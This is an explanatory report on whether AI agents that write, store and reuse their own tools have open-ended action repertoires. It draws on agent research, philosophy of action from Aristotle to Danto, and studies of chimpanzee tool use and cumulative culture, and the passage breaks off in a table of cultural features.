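# Whether AI agents that build their own tools have open-ended action repertoires

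## What an action repertoire is, and how an agent builds a tool

An action repertoire is the set of actions an agent can perform in a given setting. For animals, people and machines alike, one can ask whether this set is fixed or whether the agent can keep extending it. The question became practical for artificial intelligence when language models learned to write working programs. An AI agent that can write and run code can make a tool for itself, keep it, and call it again on a later task. Researchers have built many systems that do this since 2023.

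Some authors hold that an agent able to write any program already has an open-ended repertoire. Others deny that any algorithm can have one, and still others regard the built tools as shortcuts within a range of actions the agent had from the start. They disagree partly because they use the words "action", "tool" and "open-ended" in different ways.

### Agents, scaffolds and primitive actions

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for practitioners, notes that a model alone has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, so that it chooses an action, receives the result as new text, and chooses again. That software, the scaffold, holds the model's instructions, lists the available tools, carries out the model's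 choices, and determines how much of the history goes into the model's next input. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, while the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole surrounding layer. Here, "scaffold" means the whole layer.

The model itself executes nothing. To list the files in a folder, it emits a short structured text that names a command. The scaffold recognises the text as a command, runs it, and appends the output to the record of the session, which the model then reads before it continues. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the set of actions open to an agent at each step as

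A = (D × U) ∪ {Finish(y)}

where D is the inventory of tools, U the arguments that those tools accept, and Finish(y) the action that ends the run with the answer y. An action is therefore a tool together with its arguments, and a very short inventory can yield an enormous set of actions. A single entry in D that accepts any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) gives the agent every command that anyone could type.

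An agent's primitive actions are the ones it has before it builds anything. Common ones are emitting text, running a shell command and editing a file. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) recounts that SWE-agent, an early agent for repairing software, had a small set that included file editing, command execution and testing. Some later designs have even fewer. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for web and desktop work whose only action is running a shell command. It sees the screen by running one program that takes a screenshot and another that loads the image, and it clicks by running a program that moves the mouse.

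Where primitive actions end and tools begin depends on where one starts counting. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, point out that, relative to different base actions, a tool may be a function built into a programming language, a library that the program imports, or a function that someone wrote for a single task. In Lu and colleagues' notation the ambiguity becomes exact. Their action space, the set of terminal commands, stays the same across all tasks. The set of programs that those commands can invoke changes as the agent works:

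Pₜ = P(env) ∪ P(agent, wₜ)

Here P(env) contains the programs supplied with the environment, and P(agent, wₜ) contains those the agent has written into its workspace w by step t. In the same run, the repertoire is fixed if we count types of command but grows if we count callable programs.

### From a gap to a callable program

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent that starts with only shell commands and builds more tools while it fixes software bugs. One of its tasks came from openlibrary, a codebase for cataloguing literature. Some of the test cases there are files in MARC, a format for publication records, and the agent wrote a program to read them. Suppose that some weeks later the same agent has to turn a collection of MARC records into a spreadsheet.

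In the openlibrary task, the agent needed a new tool because simple shell commands could not easily show the contents of the test files, some of which were binary. After every step, Xia and colleagues' scaffold appends a message asking the model to reflect on whether a new tool would help. On a sample of 50 problems, this message raised the average number of tools from 2.92 to 3.28. The researchers explain that the agent does not make all its tools in advance because the need for one, such as the MARC reader in this task, may not be obvious at the outset. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts agents such as ATLASS, which make a tool when the ones they have retrieved fail, with agents such as FRIDAY and STELLA, which accumulate tools ahead of need by proposing exercises for themselves or searching out a field's resources.

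The agent then writes a function, which is code that takes an input and returns an output. Wang and colleagues define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. To qualify, code that prints a file must accept the location of any such file, rather than always print the same one. The openlibrary agent's program does this. The agent did not work out the file format from scratch, because its program passes the file to a MARC reader that people had already written for the openlibrary code. The program then extracts the data about the edition and prints them, with a notice if the language is missing.

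The agent next tests the tool. *Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing through Cognitive Memory Architecture* (2025) describes this stage as a loop inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. The agent runs the code, then writes a new version based on the old code, the feedback and the task description, and repeats this until a version runs successfully. This is a weak test, since a parser can run without error and still put the author's name in the title field. A better check compares the output with a record whose contents the agent already knows. *DexAgent* (2026) describes a robot manipulation system with separate functions, called verifiers, that accept or reject what other functions produce in simulation. When that system improves a function, it works on a copy and keeps the original.

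To keep the program, the agent saves it with a description in a tool library, from which it can later retrieve it. CUAWright's library is a folder of files that stay available after the scaffold shortens the session's history. *OpenSage* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent writes both the program and its descriptive data, and the system validates the data before registering the tool. In *SEARL* (2026), a model converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the list with the tool. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends, and Xia and colleagues leave saving them to future work, so what follows must assume that the agent saved its program with the description "reads MARC records and lists their fields".

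When the spreadsheet task arrives weeks later, the agent has to find the program again. With five or ten tools, a scaffold can show the model every description at once. With hundreds, as Wang and colleagues explain, the descriptions no longer fit, so a search has to produce a shortlist first. OpenSage sorts tools into nested directories with a summary at each level, so the agent opens only the branch it needs. The wording of a description affects whether a search finds the tool. If the agent had described its program by its first use, as a "debugging script for missing languages", a search for ways to convert MARC records might well have missed it.

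Last, the agent calls the program by giving its name and the location of a file. The scaffold runs the program, and the output enters the session. To make the spreadsheet, the agent writes a second function, a converter, which calls the parser on each record and arranges the results in columns. The converter goes into the library too, so a later tool can call it without dealing with MARC. *LACUNA* (2026) gives a small, real example of this kind of composition. Given the task of reminding a colleague about a meeting, the model writes a few lines that look up the time with a memory function and pass the result to an email function.

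Agents often stop partway through this sequence. Lu and colleagues counted 776 executable files that their agent created across 105 desktop tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The agent ran only 192 of them, about a quarter, in more than one command. A program that an agent runs once and never uses again adds little to its lasting repertoire, though whether building and reusing programs improves the agent's results is a separate question.

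Libraries may also hold skills, which are stored packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a class of tasks. Either people or agents can write them. In the format that *SkillNet* (2026) describes, a skill is a folder with a central file named SKILL.md, which the agent reads in full only when a task matches the skill's description. *SkillJuror* (2026) adds that supporting files load on demand, which keeps the model's context short. The MARC parser and the converter could be stored in one such folder, with a note on which records tend to cause problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes tools, which offer operations, from skills, which record how and when to use operations. DexAgent doesn't follow this distinction, since its "skills" are ordinary Python functions, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) says the literature often conflates tool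 use, fixed instructions and procedural routines.

### Using a tool, building a tool, changing the scaffold

An agent that runs a ready-made search program is using a supplied tool, whereas the openlibrary agent built its own. Building a tool differs from an ordinary tool call because it adds to the agent's inventory, if the system keeps the result. This holds even in systems where the agent builds by calling a supplied tool. *SEARL*, for example, gives its agent a ready-made tool whose arguments include the name, description and code of a new tool. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat expanding a toolset as a different capability from calling tools, retrieving them or coordinating several of them.

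Changing the scaffold goes a step further than building tools, but authors often conflate the two. Xia and colleagues present Live-SWE-agent as modifying its own scaffold, yet they also state that they leave the agent's loop unchanged, and they list changes to the system prompt and the workflow as future work. By the definitions above, their agent builds tools but doesn't change the rest of its scaffold. The systems they compare it with, including the Darwin-Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, do rewrite their own scaffold code and then test each version on benchmark problems. One run of the Darwin-Gödel Machine costs about $22,000.

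CUAWright's scaffold cuts the output of any command on a desktop task to 16,000 characters. An agent that builds tools can work around this limit, for example by writing a parser that prints only the language field, while an agent that edits its scaffold could remove it. Neither change affects the model's parameters. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use "model self-improvement" mainly for work on the model's internal capabilities, and place agents that adapt through tools, memory and feedback in a neighbouring category.

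### Four senses of "open-ended"

The four senses below are working distinctions for this report, and the literature has no agreed names for them. "Budget" means the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), computing time or money that an agent may spend on a task.

| Sense | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unlimited in number | There are infinitely many different sequences of actions the agent could perform. |
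| Wider at a fixed budget | Building tools brings results within reach that the same budget did not reach before. |
| Growing without levelling off | The agent keeps adding useful new actions for as long as it runs. |
| New in kind | The agent comes to do things that no description of its starting repertoire covered. |

Even a very simple agent can have an unlimited number of possible action sequences. A device that could only switch a lamp on and off would have them if nothing limited the length of the run, and the openlibrary agent has them before it writes any code. *OMNI*, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, describes a similar problem in research on agents that keep learning new behaviours. A vast environment holds infinitely many possible tasks, and countless tasks that an agent could learn are uninteresting, for instance because they differ only slightly from ones it has already learned.

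A wider reach at a fixed budget is more demanding. Suppose reading one record by hand takes 2,000 tokens, writing and testing a parser takes 10,000, and each call to the parser takes 100. With 50,000 tokens, the agent can read 25 records by hand or 400 with the parser. But if there is only one record, using the parser takes 10,100 tokens instead of 2,000. So the gain depends on the task as much as on the tool. The gain also doesn't imply that the repertoire will keep growing, since an agent may write one excellent parser and never build another tool.

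An agent's stock of useful tools keeps growing only if the agent keeps encountering gaps to fill. An archive with records in four formats gives it reason to write four parsers and a few converters, and then there is little left to add. If new formats keep arriving, the agent can keep adding tools, but each may be just another parser, so the stock would grow indefinitely without gaining anything new in kind. Growth also doesn't guarantee that the agent can do more on a fixed budget. A larger library takes more searching, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* cautions that new tools can make an agent more brittle if nobody validates, documents and integrates them properly.

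Whether an action is new in kind depends on how we describe what the agent could do at the start. If we say it could "view, search and edit text files", then decoding binary catalogue records is a new kind of action, and one tool is enough to add it, even if the agent never builds another. If we say it could "run any shell command", then what the parser and the converter do was already in its repertoire. Much of the dispute over repertoires is about which description is right.

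### Novel and learnable, to an observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a formal definition that cuts across these four senses. Under their definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when it produces a sequence of artifacts that are both novel and learnable to that observer. Artifacts can be aircraft designs, game strategies or, here, built tools. The observer watches the sequence up to time t, forms a statistical model of it, and predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T. The size of the error is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its expected value.

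Novelty requires that for an observer whose knowledge stops at t there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability requires that longer observation makes any given later artifact easier to predict:

for all T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two conditions, novelty and learnability, with a television. Random static is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer understands that it is random. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels, the television continues to surprise the viewer, but it is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next. Similarly, an endless run of near-identical parsers would not be novel, and a stream of unrelated programs would not be learnable. A parser, a converter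 that calls it, and a program that uses both to find conflicting catalogue entries might meet both conditions for a while. In 2023, Sigaud and colleagues had proposed a weaker definition, which requires only that, at any time, the process will later generate something new from the observer's point of view. Hughes and colleagues cite the exclusion of white noise as an advantage of their own definition.

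The definition refers to an observer, so a claim that an agent's repertoire is open-ended must say for whom. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. Its designs are novel to a mouse, but the mouse cannot learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them but finds nothing new. Similarly, a programmer who works with catalogues would expect a converter to follow the parser, but a newcomer might not. A system can also stop being open-ended for an observer without changing its behaviour, once its artifacts go beyond what that observer can understand.

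Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems that stay open-ended indefinitely from those that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, is in the second group because its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. No finite experiment can directly confirm that a system, including a tool-building agent, is open-ended indefinitely.

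Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness can be measured, rather than left to taste, once somebody fixes the observer, for instance by testing how well people predict the system's next output. They add that reasonable observers might eventually agree if reasonable prediction means something close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data, but they leave that question open. Fixing the observer is enough for experiments on agents, as long as the experimenters name the observer and keep the same one throughout.

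A system can meet the definition's requirements of novelty and learnability and still have gaps in what it can handle. Researchers have found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that defeat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program. An agent could likewise keep building more surprising catalogue tools and never become able to handle a sound recording. The definition also concerns what a system produces, whereas a repertoire includes actions that the agent could perform but never does. A record of the tools an agent has built is therefore direct evidence about growth, but only indirect evidence about the limits of what the agent can do.

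## Fixed and open repertoires in the philosophy of action

Philosophers contrasted fixed and open repertoires long before computer programs existed, usually by comparing other animals with people. A crab can do a few things with its claws, whereas a person can pick up a hammer, a pen or a rope. Most of these philosophers thought that people can do far more than their bodies alone would suggest. They disagreed about what gives people this extra range, and whether it consists of new actions or only new results of old ones.

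### The hand and the universal instrument

Some of Aristotle's contemporaries thought that nature had equipped humans badly, leaving them barefoot, naked and unarmed. Aristotle replies in *On the Parts of Animals* that every other animal has a single means of defence it can never change, as if it had to sleep with its sandals on, whereas a person can change weapons at will. The hand can act as a talon, hoof, horn, spear or sword because it can grasp and hold them all. He attributes this ability to the hand's structure. The fingers can spread and close, and work singly or in combination. The short, thick thumb presses from below while the fingers press from above, clamping the object between them.

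The hand is therefore a fixed organ that can hold an open range of instruments. Aristotle calls it "an instrument for further instruments" and counts it as many organs rather than one. But he doesn't think that people owe their range to the hand alone. He argues that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent animals, whereas Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, held that they are the most intelligent because they have hands. Aristotle's reason is that nature gives an organ to the animal that can use it, just as it makes more sense to give a flute to a flute-player than to teach the flute to whoever owns one. His argument concerns number, one of the four senses of "open-ended". He says that other animals have one mode of defence while people have many, and he sets no upper limit on the instruments that a hand can take up, though he doesn't claim that the stock of instruments keeps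 growing.

René Descartes, in part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), attributed the range of human action to reason. He called reason a universal instrument that can serve in every kind of situation, whereas bodily organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He thought there would be two ways to tell a person from a machine that looked like a human body and imitated human actions as far as practically possible. First, the machine might utter words, even suitable ones when someone touched part of its body, but it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge.

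Descartes argued that if every action needs its own arrangement, a machine that could cope with all the circumstances of life would need more arrangements than anyone could build into it. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, though not a contradiction. He treated animals in the same way, comparing those that surpass people at particular tasks to a clock, which tells the time better than people do. His claim is about new kinds of circumstances, which reason can deal with even when nobody has provided for them.

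The weak point in Descartes's argument is the premise that each action needs its own arrangement of organs. The hand, as Aristotle describes it, is a counterexample, because the same fingers and thumb can hold a spear or a sword. Descartes could answer that the hand is this versatile only when reason directs it. His premise would then cover only organs that work without reason, and he would still have to show that no such organ could serve many purposes.

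### Tools that make tools

Bergson (1907), in *Creative Evolution*, defined intelligence as the faculty of making artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and of varying them indefinitely. He suggested that our species deserves the name *Homo faber*, the maker, more than *Homo sapiens*. Instinct also uses instruments, he argued, but they are parts of the animal's body, and the animal inherits the ability to use them. One kind of wasp, for example, stings its prey at exactly the nerve centres that leave it motionless but alive. Such feats are often perfect, but they hardly vary, because a change in the instrument would mean a change in the species.

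Bergson traced the difference between instinct and intelligence to what each knows without learning. In his account, instinct is innate knowledge of a particular thing, such as where the bee will go. Intelligence begins with only a grasp of general relations, such as cause and effect, and no knowledge of any object. He compared this to a schoolboy who knows that the teacher is about to dictate a fraction and draws the line before hearing either number. Any two numbers can then go above and below it. Intelligence therefore has a small, fixed set of relations, but the things a person can relate with them are open.

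According to Bergson, a tool takes effort to make, is usually awkward to handle, and meets an immediate need less well than a natural organ, but its advantage increases as the need becomes less urgent. This is a claim about what an agent can achieve with given resources, the second of the four senses, and he qualifies it heavily. The benefits and drawbacks of tools and organs roughly balance early on, and intelligence gains a clear advantage only once people build machines that build other things. He also describes Newcomen's early steam engine, which needed someone to open and close its taps. A boy who was tired of this job supposedly tied the tap handles to the engine's moving beam, so that the engine worked its own taps. This made the engine only slightly more complex, but it freed the boy to play.

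Bergson makes two stronger claims. The first is that a tool, being made of inert matter, can take any form and serve any purpose, and so gives its maker "an unlimited number of powers". The second is that these powers keep growing without levelling off, because each need a tool satisfies creates another, so people never settle into the closed round of activity to which instinct tends. The first claim is easier to accept, though the fact that people can shape matter in endless ways doesn't show that endlessly many of the shapes would be useful. For the second, Bergson relies on history, especially that of the steam engine, whose effects on society people were only beginning to feel a century after its invention. That history is finite, so it is evidence only that growth has not stopped yet. Bergson himself accepts some limits in a later passage of the book, reprinted as *The Meaning of Evolution*,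 where he writes that the creative impulse of life is finite and cannot create absolutely, because it has to work with matter.

### Basic actions

In 1965 the American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" for what stays the same when a person picks up a tool. Someone may move a stone by pushing it, but people don't ordinarily move an arm by doing some further thing, so moving an arm is ordinarily basic. Danto originally defined an action as basic exactly when no distinct action by the same agent causes it. This definition is too broad. Lynch (2019), in *Knowing How, Basic Actions, and Ways of Doing Things*, mentions a person who bids at an auction by raising a hand. Raising the hand constitutes the bid and doesn't cause it, so bidding would count as basic. Lynch instead uses what he calls the standard definition, on which a basic action is one that the agent does, but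 not by doing anything else.

Lynch proposes a test for what counts as "anything else". If somebody does V by doing U, then U is something else if and only if doing U does not entail doing V. Waving a hand doesn't entail getting rid of a fly, since the fly may stay. Getting rid of a fly by waving a hand is therefore not a basic action.

Lynch also applies the test to an objection from Douglas Lavin and Michael Thompson, who deny that there are any basic actions. They argue that to wave a hand as far as the fly, one must first move it part of the way, and before that a smaller part, and so on without end, so there is nothing that one simply does. Lynch answers that the first part of the movement does not get the hand to the fly. Only all the parts together do, and doing them all entails doing the whole, so by his test doing them is not doing something else. If Lavin and Thompson were right,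 there would be no basic actions from which to start counting a repertoire.

Danto described basic actions as "gifts" that people have without earning them. Almost everyone can blink or turn their head without instruction. If a person's repertoire consists only of such gifts, a tool adds nothing to it. A person who swats a fly with a rolled-up newspaper makes much the same arm movement as one who waves it away with a bare hand. A fixed set of movements has an open range of effects in different surroundings. In "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that people never do more than move their bodies and that nature does the rest.

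In *Action, Knowledge, and Representation* (1976), Danto recalled that basic actions were originally important as part of an attempt to rethink how the mind is related to the body. He did not introduce them to measure repertoires, so whether the stock of basic actions is fixed is a further question, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Lynch notes that some philosophers of action think learned actions, such as tying one's shoelaces, can be basic in certain cases. Even some of the simplest movements, such as wiggling one's ears, have to be learned. *Action and Aberration* points out that what is basic also depends on the occasion. People usually raise an arm without doing anything else first, but a person who lifts one arm with the other does not raise it as a basic action. Amaya's *Slip-Proof Actions* proposes that an action is basic for a particular agent if and only if that agent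 cannot slip, which is a common kind of mistake, in performing it. Two people could then have different stocks of basic actions, and the proposal does not rule out changes in one person's stock over time.

### Stored responses and means-end reasoning

A list of basic actions does not explain how an agent finds the right one in a new situation. David Papineau addresses this problem in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), starting with simple creatures whose behaviour consists of stored responses of roughly the form "in condition C, with need D, do R". Evolution may supply a response, or the creature may learn one that has led to a reward. Each response embodies a general fact, for instance that drinking from a pond relieves thirst, but the creature can use that fact only in that response.

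A creature that reasons from means to ends represents general facts explicitly, so it can combine them. If an animal knows that it can knock down fruit with a long stick, and that a snapped branch makes a long stick, it could break off a branch to get fruit, even though breaking branches has never brought it any reward. A creature without such reasoning has a fixed list of responses until evolution or reward adds to it. The reasoner's repertoire is open to whatever follows from the facts it knows. This can include kinds of action that are not on any stored list, even if the movements involved are familiar. Reasoning may also save effort, because one inference can replace many trials.

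Kim Sterelny describes a related difference as a scale. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he uses "response breadth" for the range of behaviour that a single piece of information can guide. A cockroach that runs whenever it feels a puff of air has very little breadth, because the information leads to only one response. A monkey that detects a leopard nearby might climb, hide, call out or avoid the place the next day. At the far end of the scale are what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, such as human beliefs, which track some feature of the world without being tied to any particular response. Greater breadth gives an animal more options with the same information and body, but the options do not become unlimited at any point on the scale. Sterelny's account is mainly about how many responses an animal has available, and it gives no reason to expect that number to keep growing.

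### Affordances

What an agent can do also depends on its surroundings. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what things offer an agent. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use it for relations between a living agent and the world as that agent perceives it that bear on the agent's goals. These relations include obstacles as well as opportunities. For example, a low wall is a seat for a tired adult but a barrier for a toddler who wants to reach the other side. Because affordances depend on the agent as well as the object, they cannot be identified by listing the objects in a place.

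In Denis Walsh's (2015) account, as Roli and colleagues report it, an organism's goals, repertoire of actions and affordances presuppose and generate one another. If the toddler learns to climb, for example, the wall that was a barrier now affords a lookout. From there the child sees a tree and forms a new goal, to reach its branches, which requires another way of climbing.

Danto's account leaves a stock of movements fixed and Bergson's leaves a set of innate relations fixed, but Walsh's fixes no goals, actions or affordances in advance. This is openness in the fourth sense, newness in kind, because nobody can list an agent's future actions if the goals and affordances that would define them don't exist yet. Roli and colleagues build on this to argue that no algorithm can do what organisms do with affordances. However, the mutual dependence of goals, actions and affordances doesn't guarantee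 that a repertoire will grow. They could also settle into a pattern in which each keeps the others as they are, and the life of the Sitaris beetle looks very much like such a pattern. So Walsh's account explains how a repertoire can change in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand, but whether it keeps changing in such ways depends on other facts.

### Whether an open repertoire needs new basic actions

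Like the device that only switches a lamp on and off, a person with a fixed stock of movements has an unlimited number of possible sequences, most of them pointless. But even a very small stock of movements can produce results of great value. After a stroke left him almost completely paralysed, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, published in 1997, by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. Blinking was a basic action he had always had, and an arrangement with another person made it a way of writing.

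Whether Bauby gained a new action or an old action gained a new effect depends on how we count actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general question with a person who moves her head and thereby indicates agreement, or shakes an insect off her ear. On one view, the movement generates a further action, such as agreeing. On the other, there is only one action, which can be described in many ways. People who acquire a tool therefore acquire new actions if the first view is correct, and perform the same sort of movements under new descriptions if the second is. Both sides can agree about everything the person can now bring about, so whether the repertoire is open in any sense that matters in practice should not depend on which view is right.

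Philosophers disagree more substantially about the movements themselves. In *The Meaning of Evolution*, Bergson claims that humans can acquire any kind of motor habit, whereas even an ape can combine new movements only within strict limits. He says the human brain can set up an unlimited number of motor mechanisms. If so, Danto's gifts are only the repertoire people start with.

However, a new motor habit may be just a smooth combination of old movements. A child ties a shoelace in steps, such as making a loop and then passing the other end around it. A practised adult simply ties it, which is why some philosophers would call the adult's action basic. But the adult's fingers make much the same movements as the child's. Practice has reduced the attention they need, so the adult can hold a conversation at the same time. Like the boy who no longer had to work the taps, the adult can do more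 with the same resources. New basic actions like this widen a repertoire in the second sense, but they aren't needed to produce effects that are new in kind.

An agent's repertoire can therefore be open in all four senses even if its stock of basic actions is fixed, as long as its surroundings supply materials, tools or other people that turn its movements into new effects. The stock still sets a limit, because the agent can bring about only what some sequence of its basic actions would cause in its surroundings. For example, someone who could not make any voluntary movements could not use a hammer.

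### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin held in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree. If he was right, it may be a mistake to divide repertoires into fixed and open ones, since some would just be longer than others. Aristotle's wording suits Darwin's view, since he calls the hand the "most variously serviceable" of instruments and humans the animals most capable of learning varied crafts. Bergson himself lists cases that are awkward for a sharp division: apes and elephants occasionally use tools, a fox recognises a trap, and bees that have to build in the open air adapt their construction intelligently. Biologists have since described many animals that make tools. Bergson also admits that he distinguishes instinct and intelligence more sharply than he should, because neither occurs in a pure state.

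Descartes argued that animals have no reason at all, rather than less of it than humans. His evidence was that even people of very limited intelligence can put words together to make their thoughts understood, and people born deaf and mute invent signs for the purpose, while no animal, however well endowed, does anything similar. An animal that passed this test even in part would undermine his argument.

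Bergson has a reply that can hold even if there are mixed cases. He thinks the main error in philosophies of nature since Aristotle has been to rank plant life, instinct and reason as successive degrees of one tendency, when they are directions in which life diverged. In the later passage he adds that a limited range differs in kind from an unlimited one, like "the closed and the open". In his view, an animal can enlarge the habits of its species by its own initiative, but it only creates a new routine, so its range remains limited.

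The logical part of this reply is sound. Adding items one at a time never makes a finite list infinite, but a small change in a mechanism can remove a limit. Suppose a counter with three wheels stops at 999, and a second counter is identical except that it adds a wheel whenever it needs another digit. The two differ in one component, but only the first has a highest number. Human and ape brains could likewise differ only slightly and still support repertoires that differ in kind.

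But Bergson also has to show that people are in fact on the unlimited side and animals on the limited one. An unlimited number of actions won't separate them, since animals have that too, so the difference would have to be in whether the repertoire grows or gains new kinds of action. Bergson can point to the long record of human inventions and to the way animals return to routine, which is strong evidence of a very large difference. This evidence does not settle whether animals are unable to keep extending what they do, or do so only slowly and lose most of what they gain. Definitions of instinct and intelligence can't settle that either, so we need to observe what animals make and whether later generations build on it.

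## Tool-making in animals and in human culture

Chimpanzees in parts of West Africa crack nuts by placing them on an anvil and hitting them with a stone or a piece of wood. At one site, archaeologists found nut-cracking stones about 4,300 years old that suit the same movements chimpanzees make today (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020, *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*). Over the same period, people went from bronze tools to computers. Perhaps each chimpanzee works out nut-cracking for itself and so has nothing to build on, or perhaps chimpanzees copy the technique from one another and there is little left to improve. If the first explanation is right and holds for everything apes do, no generation can extend their repertoire beyond a fixed limit.

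### What any ape could reinvent

Tennie and others proposed in 2009 that each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the behaviours that its members could arrive at individually in suitable surroundings, with enough motivation and at the right age. On this account, a young chimpanzee that watches others crack nuts learns to pay attention to nuts and stones, and then finds the movements by itself. Social learning would then affect how common a behaviour is in a group, but typically not its form. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* adds that latent solutions are not instincts, since genes, surroundings and even complex thought can all contribute to them.

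Tennie and colleagues illustrate the idea with two versions of the telephone game. In the usual version, players whisper a sentence along a chain and errors build up, so "The fox jumps over the fence" may end as "chicken soup". In the second version, players pass on only a tap on the shoulder, and each tap prompts a helper to whisper the original sentence to the next player. The sentence stays almost the same throughout, which an onlooker might mistake for very accurate copying. Because the players copy nothing from one another, none can build on a change that another has made.

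Humans also have a zone of latent solutions, but they get beyond it by copying know-how (the details of how to do something) and then modifying it. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell, Tennie and colleagues therefore call ape culture bounded and human culture unbounded.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, captive chimpanzees reinvented the wild technique of scooping up algae. The evidence on nut-cracking is less clear. Researchers reported signs of it in Cameroon, 1,700 km from the West African groups that crack nuts, which suggests that chimpanzees invented it at least twice. But nobody saw them do it, and *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* notes that the tools may have belonged to people. None of the chimpanzees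 in that study cracked nuts with tools. The long stability of nut-cracking does not settle the question either. Tennie and colleagues themselves mention a kind of bone tool that Neanderthals made and people still use in a similar form, apparently because it is hard to improve.

### Learning what no ape had invented

If apes can do only what each could invent alone, they should not be able to learn from one another a skill that none of them invents. For more than a year, Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones where wild chimpanzees who did not crack nuts could find them. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits between them, and none learned to crack a nut. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts.

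van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, used a reward that their animals clearly wanted. They placed a box of peanuts in the enclosures of two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay nearby. In three months nobody solved the box, although in each group the chimpanzees once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts.

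The researchers then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Each had watched at least nine successes before managing one, and those who had watched more tended to learn sooner. However, one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successes and never operated the box.

This is good evidence against a strict boundary, but it doesn't rule out Tennie's account. Van Leeuwen and colleagues concede that the learners may have picked up only which objects mattered and where to use them, which the account allows. People also devised the solution, so the experiment shows that chimpanzees can acquire a skill they had not invented themselves, but leaves open whether they would ever produce a steady supply of such skills. Chimpanzees also don't learn everything that people show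 them. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn this skill under six conditions.

### Accumulation that stops

If chimpanzees can copy, copying alone may not explain why human culture has gone so much further. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with two biological forms of inheritance. In epigenetic inheritance, offspring inherit changes in how genes operate without changes in the gene sequence. In parental effects, a parent's condition or behaviour influences its young other than through their genes. They conclude that neither cumulative change nor faithful transmission is unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain its power.

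Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* gives some of Morgan's examples from animals. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically distinct from wild fungus. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. In an experiment that van Leeuwen and colleagues describe, homing pigeons' routes became more efficient over several generations as newcomers joined experienced birds.

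Not everyone accepts that such cases are cumulative culture. *The transition from animal to human culture* maintains that animal traditions generally do not improve or become more complex, and Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, finds that the proposed cases typically lack a sustained rise in complexity. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The pigeons improved on earlier birds' routes, but no route home can be shorter than a straight line, so this kind of improvement has to end.

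Morgan and Feldman go on to weigh seven other features that might account for the power of human culture:

| Feature | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Inheritance of acquired characters | Whether individuals pass on what they gained during their own lives |
| Pathways of inheritance | Whether individuals inherit only from parents or also from peers and strangers |
| Non-random generation of variation | Whether new variants arise by chance or because somebody is trying to solve a problem |
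| Scope of heritable variation | How wide a range of variants the system can produce and pass on |
| Effects on organismal fitness | How far inherited traits help an individual to survive and reproduce |
| Effects on genetic fitness | How far they help the individual's genes to spread |
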